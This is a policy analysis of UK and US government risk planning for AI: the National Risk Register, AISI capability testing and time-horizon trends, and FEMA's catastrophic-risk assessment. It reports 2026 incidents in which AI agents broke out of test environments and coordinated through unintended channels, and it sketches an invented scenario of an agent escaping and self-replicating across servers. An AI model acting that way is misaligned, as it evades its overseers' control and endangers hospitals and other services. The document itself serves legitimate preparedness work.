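The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and is meant for people who plan for emergencies in public bodies, businesses and charities. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), one department takes charge of each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact. A panel of experts with an independent chair then reviews the result.

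For each risk, the department describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version of the emergency that is still plausible, rather than assessing every form it could take. Using the same rule for every risk keeps planners from comparing a mild flood with the deadliest imaginable epidemic. Official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) required each scenario to be based on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent.

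The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. Planners base the impact score on the most severe of seven kinds of harm, which include deaths, lost services and economic damage. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets out both scales.

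| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The two scores place each risk in one of the 25 squares of a grid called the risk matrix. A cyberattack on data infrastructure is one of the new risks in 2026. In its worst-case scenario, a sophisticated attacker breaks into one or more data centres where many companies keep their servers, and steals customer records and business secrets. Getting the systems running again takes days or weeks, and restoring the information could take years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, so the attack scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen has the same likelihood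 score but an impact score of 5, because up to half the population could fall ill.

The published figures for the cyberattack are up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Attacks on water companies and police systems have the same scores, so these figures are probably the limits of the "moderate" band rather than a forecast for a data centre. Infosecurity Magazine describes a 5–25% chance as "highly unlikely", while the government's guide labels the same band "High". Both labels make sense, since a one-in-five chance is unlikely in everyday terms but high for a national emergency, but a reader who sees only one of them could be misled.

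The different assessment periods add to the difficulty. According to the National Audit Office, the government in 2025 also put the chance of severe space weather at 5–25%, but over five years rather than two. If the yearly chance of the data-centre attack stayed constant, its 5–25% over two years would become about 12–51% over five. Two risks in the same column of the matrix can therefore have quite different yearly likelihoods.

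### Why long-term AI risk fits badly

The data-centre attack is an acute risk, meaning a discrete event that would need an emergency response. A chronic risk, in the government's terms, is a long-lasting challenge that does harm over time and can make acute risks more likely or worse. Much of the long-term danger from AI is chronic. If the benefits department in the example for the 2030 scenarios slowly lost the ability to take its work back from AI agents, that would be a disaster with no start date, so planners could not say whether it had happened within five years.

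Planners also lack a base rate, the frequency of similar past events, for AI escaping human control. Experts can still offer a number, but its place on the matrix depends on when the danger comes, which nobody knows. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. If the figure is exactly 10% and the yearly chance is constant, the chance over five years is about 5%, which just scores a 4. If nine-tenths of the danger comes in the second five years, the chance over the first five is about 1%, on the border between a 2 and a 3. If almost all of it comes late, the score is 1, so the same estimate could go in any of four columns.

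The assessment period is also a problem. The assessments cover malicious risks over two years and accidental ones over five, but loss of control is hard to class as either, so planners would have to choose a period before they could begin. An AI system that resists shutdown might adapt to its opponents' defences as a human attacker would, though nobody ordered it to. The impact scale also stops at 5, so a disaster that killed everyone in Britain would get the same score as a national power cut.

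Choosing one worst case can mislead planners even for a familiar danger. Before Covid-19, the government based its pandemic scenario on influenza, and it has since widened its planning to all five routes by which a disease can spread. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the academy's review of the government's risk assessment method, recommends developing scenarios to explore uncertainty. Planners would need several scenarios for AI, because experts disagree far more about its worst case.

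### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) assessed 89 risks and listed AI separately, in a short section on chronic risks. This acknowledged the problem but did little about it, because chronic risks had no worst-case scenario and no place on the risk matrix.

In July 2025 the government published the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science and chose 26 risks after consulting officials and outside experts. They range from climate change and terrorism to plant pests and skills shortages. (End-to-end encryption is on the list but has no published assessment, because the government is still reviewing it.)

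The two offices did not use probabilities because they judged them less useful for risks that last for decades and spread through many systems. For each risk, they reviewed the published evidence on its current state, then used existing government scenarios and new workshops to describe how it might develop. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

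The government suggests that readers try a similar exercise by picking several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writing short scenarios in which they combine. In its own example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Firms try to hire more people to defend them, but too few people have the skills. Participants then project the scenario up to 20 years ahead and decide what to change now. A hospital trust could do this in an afternoon and find a weakness in its plans without estimating any probabilities.

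The 26 risks are not ranked, which is a drawback. A finance minister with money for only three of them would get no help in choosing between AI and plant pests. The register's scores may be rough, but scoring requires planners to compare risks.

### What the AI entry covers

The AI entry is four pages long and concentrates on frontier AI. It reports that, on current evidence, the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, which would be growth of eight to sixteen times a year. The figure comes from a government review published in 2023, so it was already old for this field. Most of the evidence is about harms that were already visible. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and attackers can corrupt a model by planting harmful data in its training set. Criminals use AI for fraud and to produce images of child sexual abuse. Automation could also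 reduce income tax receipts if fewer people have jobs.

The entry separates short-term trajectories from longer-term uncertainties. In the short term, AI-generated disinformation could deepen mistrust of government and the media, especially among people who have lost their jobs, and open-source models could help less skilled attackers. The longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will destroy or create, and whether an arms race between countries will make it harder to agree on rules against misuse.

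The government lists opportunities as "additional benefits" of acting on the risk. AI could make work more efficient, raise tax revenue and help doctors diagnose illness and find new drugs. It could also help the country cope with an ageing population, predict natural hazards and develop green technology. These benefits are sensible but very general, and the government does not say how large any of them might be or what officials would have to do to get them.

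The map of connections is more useful. It links AI to seven other risks, including organised crime, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons. It also shows how large technology companies can afford to build the best AI models, which then make the companies even more powerful. Without the map, an official who works on competition policy might not think of their work as AI safety policy.

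The government gives three examples of mitigations, all of which already existed. The AI Security Institute tests advanced systems, the NHS AI Lab brings health services together with universities and technology companies, and a new Laboratory for AI Security Research works on cyber defence. None of these would do much about unemployment or an arms race, the two longer-term uncertainties in the same entry.

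The biggest gap is that the entry never mentions loss of control over AI. The closest it comes is a remark that AI could advance faster than safety measures. This is odd, because the Government Office for Science, which helped to write the analysis, describes loss of control at length in its scenarios for 2030. A document about slow dangers that are hard to quantify was the obvious place to discuss it. The entry doesn't mention robots either, so it doesn't explain how AI that controls vehicles or care equipment might change the risks.

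### What the 2026 register includes

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office without saying yes or no. He said the government kept all the risks under review to ensure they were the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, and that it already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science and technology department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios.

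So at least one department had thought about the problem, but Jarvis gave no details of its scenarios and did not say which department would lead the response if one of them happened. Hospitals, power companies and local councils plan from the national register, so a departmental list is of little use to them unless somebody turns it into guidance.

The new edition in July added seven risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. They include the three cyberattacks, interference in elections and a widespread failure of digital systems like the one caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024. Loss of control is not among the announced additions, and the government's guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, so loss of control appears to have no entry of its own. It could still be in the classified assessment,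 since the government leaves some highly sensitive matters out of the public version.

The 2026 edition treats AI as something that makes other emergencies worse. The guide warns that AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and make them possible for people with less skill. Whenever the government updates the register, the department in charge of each risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect that risk. This is an improvement on 2023 because the long-term analysis now feeds into the scores that planners use.

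This approach works well for deliberate misuse. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The department had to protect its data and keep paying people, as it would have if the attackers hadn't used AI, so a separate entry for "cyberattack with AI" would have added little.

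### How the summer of 2026 changed the argument

Loss of control is harder to treat as an aggravating factor, because there may be no human attacker. The agent incidents of summer 2026, including one at the AI Security Institute, made it harder for officials to object, as they reasonably could before, that nobody had seen anything like it outside a laboratory. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that one agent had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through channels their operators had not intended.

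Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also gave reasons for calm. All the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes after the operators had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Some of the agents had been told they were in a simulation and continued to operate on that assumption after they reached the real internet. He said that existing security measures and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. But he also said that the organisations whose systems the agents entered had met their countries' cybersecurity standards, so ordinary good security was evidently not enough to keep the agents out.

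These incidents were far smaller than the disasters people usually mean by loss of control, and the operators regained control. They still weaken the objection that there is no triggering event, because an agent breaks into another organisation's network on a particular day and somebody has to respond.

The government's language soon changed. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It said a major incident with AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments are used to. By then, Darren Jones, who had presented the July register to Parliament, had left the Cabinet Office and was calling for a treaty on superintelligence. At the end of November, Burnham read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute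 believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

### The case for listing loss of control

In 2021, *Future Proof*, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued that Britain was badly prepared for extreme risks and gave AI as one of its main examples. A House of Lords committee spent much of the same year examining how the government plans for such risks, and concluded that officials gave too little attention to unlikely events that would do enormous damage. Both looked at risk planning as a whole, not just AI, but their reasoning applies directly to loss of control, because a government that plans only for risks it can measure will neglect some of the worst ones.

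Supporters of an entry for AI can also point to other risks in the register. It already includes a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified, a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, and a national power outage that the government considers unlikely. Planners evidently don't need a British precedent or a confident estimate to list a risk. The comparison is imperfect, because past pandemics give some idea of how often new ones arrive, and engineers understand how a grid fails. But it does show that uncertainty alone is a weak reason for leaving AI out.

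More recent pressure has come from Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, lists gaps in British AI policy, starting with the need to define the harms and the acceptable level of risk. Adding a worst-case scenario to the register would be one way to start, because a department would have to write down which harms it feared.

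### The case against

Critics can reply that the scenario would be speculation. Under the guidance, worst cases should be based on data, intelligence or precedent, and the incidents of 2026 are precedents for break-ins during tests, not for AI that nobody can stop. If planners relax the rule for AI, other groups will want their own speculative risks included, and a register full of them would be less useful for preparing for floods and heatwaves.

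A more serious objection is false precision, which was already a worry with the 2030 scenarios. If a panel chose one of the four possible columns for Hubinger's estimate, it would hide its members' disagreement. A score of 1 might reassure ministers who should be worried, and a 4 could make a guess look like a finding.

The register is also meant for emergency planners, many of whom work locally. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers one English county, uses the same likelihood bands as the national register. A fire chief in Staffordshire could probably do little about an AI system with hidden goals in an American data centre, but she can prepare for a power cut, a failure of the phone network or a hospital without computers, and she needs those plans whatever the cause. The government already prepares for consequences that many risks share, under what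 it calls an all-hazards approach.

This last objection is the strongest, but it is only partly right. A county can prepare for the effects of a blackout without knowing the cause, but the national government also has to stop the cause. If AI agents are still spreading through networks, engineers who restore a system may give the agents another target. Somebody also has to know which company made the agents and whether anyone in Britain has the power to cut off the computers they are running on, which ordinary blackout plans don't cover.

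The choice between the register and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* is easier if planners separate a sudden incident from a slow loss of control. The register could include incidents with a definite beginning, while a slow loss of control, in which people come to depend on systems they can no longer correct, would go in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The United States has instead assessed AI in a special study of global catastrophes.

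### What an entry would change

Suppose the register included an invented scenario in which an AI agent escapes from a company's test and copies itself to rented servers in several countries. Other agents built on the same model join it. Over ten days they break into the computers of British hospitals and a payments network, and each time technicians remove them, they return through a different flaw. Planners could score this scenario much as they score other cyberattacks, and publish the range of experts' estimates beside the score to show how uncertain it was.

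One department would then have to take charge, which matters because AI policy, cybersecurity and emergency response now involve several public bodies. It would need to find out how quickly it could reach the right engineers at an AI company outside working hours, and whether the operator of a British data centre would disconnect a customer on request. Hospitals could practise working without the affected systems. The department would also have to defend its scenario before an expert panel, and repeat the work when the government updated the register.

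Listing a risk also gives auditors something to check. Severe space weather has been in the register since 2011, and the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, later investigated it. But listing a risk doesn't guarantee good plans, because it can stay on a list for years with little done about it.

The government can act on a risk before adding it to the register. Narayan had already announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. It would be strange to fund preparation for such incidents and then leave them out of the register.

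An entry in the risk register would put no duty on the companies that build AI, and the measures of October 2026 put none on them either. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the measures contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration, and might apply to the hospitals and utilities that suffered the incidents rather than to the AI companies. A register helps a country prepare for an AI agent that has escaped, but making an escape less likely would take rules for the companies that run the tests.

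## Testing AI systems as early warning

Surveys, scans and scenarios all depend on people's judgement about what AI might do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, measures what AI systems can already do. Its staff give successive systems the same tasks, sometimes before the systems are released to the public, and track how quickly the results improve. Officials can use these trends to spot a dangerous ability while it is still developing.

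The first public overview of the results, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of work with more than 30 systems, mostly large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

### What AISI tests and how it scores the results

The simplest tests are questions. AISI wrote two sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as laboratory techniques and experimental design. People with PhDs provided scores for comparison. Other tests require a longer piece of work, such as a protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). AI models mark each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. Scientists then tried some protocols in a laboratory to check the marks.

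In agent tests, a model works with software tools on a task, such as finding a weakness in a computer system and using it to break in. The longest of these tests take place in a cyber range, a network that AISI builds to resemble a real target.

The same model can complete a task once and fail it the next time, so AISI usually allows ten attempts. Three successes in ten give a score of 30% for that task, and the model's overall score is the average across tasks. A model that scored 30%, 50% and 100% on three tasks would average 60%. AISI also calculates a standard error, which is the spread of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here it would be about 21 percentage points, which is far too large to tell whether this model was better than one that averaged 50%.

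AISI's charts show the best score any model had reached by each date. The line can therefore never fall, and it reflects the leading systems rather than typical ones.

### The results up to 2025

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for someone with 1–3 years' experience | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
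| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above them, 2025 |
| Solving problems in laboratory work | First model ahead of experts, mid-2024 | Almost 90% above experts, 2025 |

The comparisons with experts are relative. Biologists scored only 38% on the open-ended questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%.

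For the first time, in 2025, a model also completed a cyber task that normally requires more than ten years' experience. Models were still poor at long attacks. In one cyber range with nine stages, they increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two.

The biology result most relevant to misuse came from an AISI study that asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the AI users would have. The same abilities are useful to honest researchers. AI can write a protocol in seconds that would take an expert several hours, and could cut the design of plasmids, the rings of DNA used in genetic engineering,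 from weeks to days. Models could not yet design plasmids from start to finish.

To assess autonomy, AISI tested some of the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They were worse at installing themselves on new computers and staying there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

### How to calculate a doubling time

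To turn scores into a trend, AISI borrowed a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. A two-hour horizon means two hours of human work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

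METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then fits a curve that relates an AI system's chance of success to the length of the task. A simple version of the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the system has a 50% chance on a one-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute task. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

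The doubling time is how long the horizon of the best systems takes to double. If the best system has a horizon of 10 minutes and the best one 18 months later has a horizon of 80 minutes, the horizon has doubled three times, so the doubling time is 18 ÷ 3, or six months. If the second horizon were 40 minutes, it would have doubled only twice, and the doubling time would be nine months. With only two points, one poor measurement can change the result this much, so AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of all the systems that were the best of their time.

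### The cyber trend and the yearly review

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. In May it reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had done substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether their results were a one-off jump or part of a new, faster trend.

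These estimates rest on fairly thin data. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI timed human experts on over a third of all the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also had few models to fit the curve to, though leaving out any one of them changed the estimate from 4.7 months to no less than 4.1 and no more than 5.0. Other researchers' results give similar rates. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, and Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The agreement makes the general speed believable, though the figures are not reliable to a tenth of a month.

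The difference between the two estimates is large for a plan that officials review once a year. The horizon grows 2.8 times between reviews if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months. If a department also takes six months to write the plan, its evidence is 18 months old by the next review, and the horizon has grown 4.8 or 14 times, respectively. The National Risk Register assesses cyberattacks over two years, during which the horizon would grow 8 or 34 times.

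A plan that lists which attacks AI can carry out alone would probably be wrong well before its next review, although a horizon six times as long does not necessarily mean six times as much damage, since defenders get better tools too. The rate also changes, so a department that adopted the eight-month figure in November 2025 and looked again a year later would have missed two revisions. It could still review the whole plan yearly, but update the few assumptions that depend on AI's abilities whenever AISI publishes new results.

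In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become "outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). AISI soon found that one of its own predictions was wrong. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

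The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models' safeguards were off, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes, and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had switched off one Windows security feature, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Still, the people who run these tests had expected the network to hold for longer. Even experts who see the data first can evidently be too cautious in forecasting AI, as some of Japan's survey panels were with other technologies.

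### Why METR's measure fails near the top

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it completes. If a system completes nearly everything, including the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than those tasks, but METR can't tell how much longer. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so two systems with readings of 20 and 40 hours might be equally capable.

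Estimates well below that limit are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range from 170 to 729. When METR moved to this set from an older one, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. METR later corrected a statistical mistake, which cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

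AISI has the same problem with its cyber tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

The British scenarios of 2026 also use METR's figures. In the introduction, the Government Office for Science wrote that the length of software task AI could complete about half the time had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI had first reached about 4 minutes a year earlier, with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which METR's table lists at 3.5 minutes. That was probably still the best result in March 2024, as the office's figure implies, because a version of GPT-4 from November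 2023 reached only 3.6 minutes, though METR's table lists no model from early 2024.

The trend calculated from these figures depends on the starting date. Going from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours takes about 7.7 doublings. That is one doubling every 4.6 months over the 35 months from March 2023, but one every three months over the 23 months from March 2024. An annex to the same scenarios gives a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, four minutes in March 2024 would have become about 40 minutes by February 2026, not 12 hours.

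METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, 4.3 months counting only from 2023, and 2.9 months counting only from 2024. These rates can all be roughly right because they cover different periods, so a doubling time is of little use to a planner without its dates.

### What the tests cannot show

AISI also studies people who use AI, because testing a model cannot show what happens to people who use it for years. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, AISI found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. In another study, people who researched political issues with AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet. These studies mostly describe systems already in use, so they give less warning than tests before release.

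Success on a test also doesn't mean that a business or hospital can use the system. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check, but most jobs involve other people and aims that are hard to score. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of their work than when software scores it. The people METR times are skilled but new to the work, so they take longer than someone who does it every day. So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a person's job for a day. Costs and old computer systems can delay adoption further.

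These trends don't cover robots. AISI and METR measure what language models do on computers, so a health ministry would learn almost nothing from them about when a robot will be able to lift a resident out of bed. It would need separate tests in which robots do the lifting.

Most of the tests also measure what a system can do rather than what it will do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes early plans to study whether AI systems are likely to take catastrophic actions in practice. A system may also behave differently in a test than in real use.

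### Whether governments act on a threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Computing power is easy to measure before a model's release, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because developers learn to get the same abilities from less of it.

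Britain has described a looser link between test results and decisions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) says that the institute's findings will inform policy and help companies decide how to release their models, and that regulators should respond flexibly rather than follow rigid rules. The response to Zero Energy fits this description. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) alongside the results. It told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours and disconnect old systems that they cannot protect. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports this advice but mentions no test result that officials had agreed in advance would trigger it.

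A practical reason to avoid an automatic rule is that the same model could fall on either side of a threshold, depending on how many tokens testers let it use. GPT-5.5 did not reliably complete one of AISI's six longest cyber tasks under the token limit, but it completed the task on every attempt without the limit. A usable rule would have to specify the model version, the token budget and whether safeguards were on, and AISI would need to replace the tasks as models became too capable for them.

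But without an agreed level, officials have to decide what a result means after it arrives, when companies may be about to release the model. The Zero Energy result would have been a reasonable trigger for a plan written in advance. For instance, the government could have planned to give hospitals money and engineers to replace their oldest systems once any model broke into the network. The NCSC acknowledged that the advice to disconnect those systems was not new. A hospital that still needs them for patients cannot follow that advice without replacements.

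## Long-term AI risk in United States law and intelligence

The US Congress has twice ordered officials to think about advanced AI in advance, in a 2022 law on global catastrophes and a 2025 law on defence. British officials, by contrast, tend to decide what a test result means after it arrives. From 1997, US intelligence analysts also published regular outlooks on what the world might look like in 15 to 20 years, until the government closed the unit that wrote them.

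### The *Global Trends* reports

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts now part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), wrote a *Global Trends* report for each incoming or returning administration, according to ASIS International's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust*. The seventh report, published in 2021, looked ahead to 2040.

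For the 2040 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council began with four "structural forces": demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* describes these as partly forecastable from data. Everyone who will turn 40 in 2040, for example, was already about 21 when the report appeared. The analysts then looked at less settled developments in societies, states and the international system. *National Intelligence Council Releases Global Trends Report* explains that they combined all this with the main uncertainties to produce five scenarios. According to Value Match's *CIA Global Trends A More Contested World 2040*, the report gave the council's own view rather than one that all the intelligence agencies had agreed on.

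Earlier editions had covered robots. In 2008 the council included service robots among the technologies that might break through by 2025, and in 2012 it thought automation might end the need for human labour in some factories by 2030. By 2025 service robots were cleaning floors and moving goods around warehouses, but they did little of the care work that many planners had hoped they would do.

The 2021 edition, ODNI's *Global Trends 2040*, covered AI more fully. Its technology chapter forecast that AI would benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, through better health care, safer transport, personalised education and larger harvests. AI would also create some kinds of job and eliminate others, so countries would have to retrain people. Authoritarian governments would probably use the growing supply of data to monitor and even control their populations. Armed forces that adopted AI would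 gain strong advantages, but they might also attack or escalate a conflict without meaning to. The chapter discussed robots mainly in factories, where it forecast that production lines would adjust in real time to changes in supply and demand.

A chart in the chapter divides AI into narrow AI, which performs one task, such as flying an aircraft on autopilot or filtering spam, and AGI, which matches or exceeds human capability. A note on the chart reads "AGI emergence and capability are unclear", and the analysts added little else about AGI.

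This was an honest answer in 2021, but the chart's two categories did not cover the kind of AI that came next. Less than two years later, ChatGPT could draft an essay, explain a tax form and correct a computer program, yet few people would have called it AGI. A reader who relied on the chart would have watched for a jump from spam filters to human-level machines, but the change that affected schools and employers came in between.

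Other parts of the chapter have held up well. The analysts expected rivalry between the United States and China to shape AI, and thought it would need enormous amounts of data. Both trends were already visible in 2021, so getting them right took accurate observation more than foresight.

The series had one striking success outside technology: the council warned in the 2017 edition, as ASIS International notes, that a disease could spread worldwide and damage economies. Covid-19 arrived three years later, under the administration the council had written that edition for, and the country was still badly prepared. A general outlook doesn't make any particular official responsible for preparations such as buying masks.

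### The closure of the futures unit

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation that eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, the unit within the council that produced *Global Trends*. Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025) reported that the reorganisation aimed to close or merge programmes that the office considered redundant or too partisan. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says the group was closed because it had neglected its purpose and because Gabbard's staff had found that a draft of the 2025 report broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda. The office said this agenda ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities.

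Former officials gave the New York Times a different explanation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They said some of the group's findings, especially on the threat of climate change, had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels.

Both accounts could be partly true. The office quotes nothing from the draft, so readers cannot judge whether the analysis was poor. The objection about the president's priorities is weak in any case, because a long-range outlook is most useful when it includes findings that don't fit leaders' plans.

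The office's other arguments apply poorly to the Strategic Futures Group. It justified shrinking three other centres by pointing to staff elsewhere who already did the same work, and it estimated the savings from each. It gave no such estimate for the group and named nobody who would take over the outlook. The last *Global Trends* report predates ChatGPT. Gabbard also told the intelligence research funding agency to focus on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts.

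The intelligence director has since gained a larger role in AI policy. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the current director, as one of four leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton had told senators that AI was both an opportunity and a threat, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The duties CNN lists include keeping America in the lead and coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and the public, but not studying what AI might do by 2045.

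### The law on global catastrophes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of existential and global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The law defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" across the world (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). It also called for a strategy, a national exercise to test it, and recommendations to Congress.

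The department and FEMA assigned the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for the government. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Geological record, though incomplete |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | One impact in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy |
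| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

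The chance of a supereruption is simple to calculate because geologists can count past ones and nothing people do makes the next one more likely. At a rate of one every 15,000 years, the chance over the 30 years named in the law is about 0.2%. The same calculation gives about 0.0003% for the large asteroid.

Willis and colleagues could not estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from past events, because none has happened, and there was little theoretical work to use instead. Unlike the likelihood of a volcanic eruption, it also depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI systems, such as whether a company delays the release of a dangerous model.

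Human choice doesn't fully explain the difference, because nuclear war depends on it too. A range from negligible to over 80% is hardly more useful than no estimate. But scientists know what a nuclear weapon does to a city, so planners at least know what they are preparing for. Experts disagree about both the odds of an AI disaster and the form it would take.

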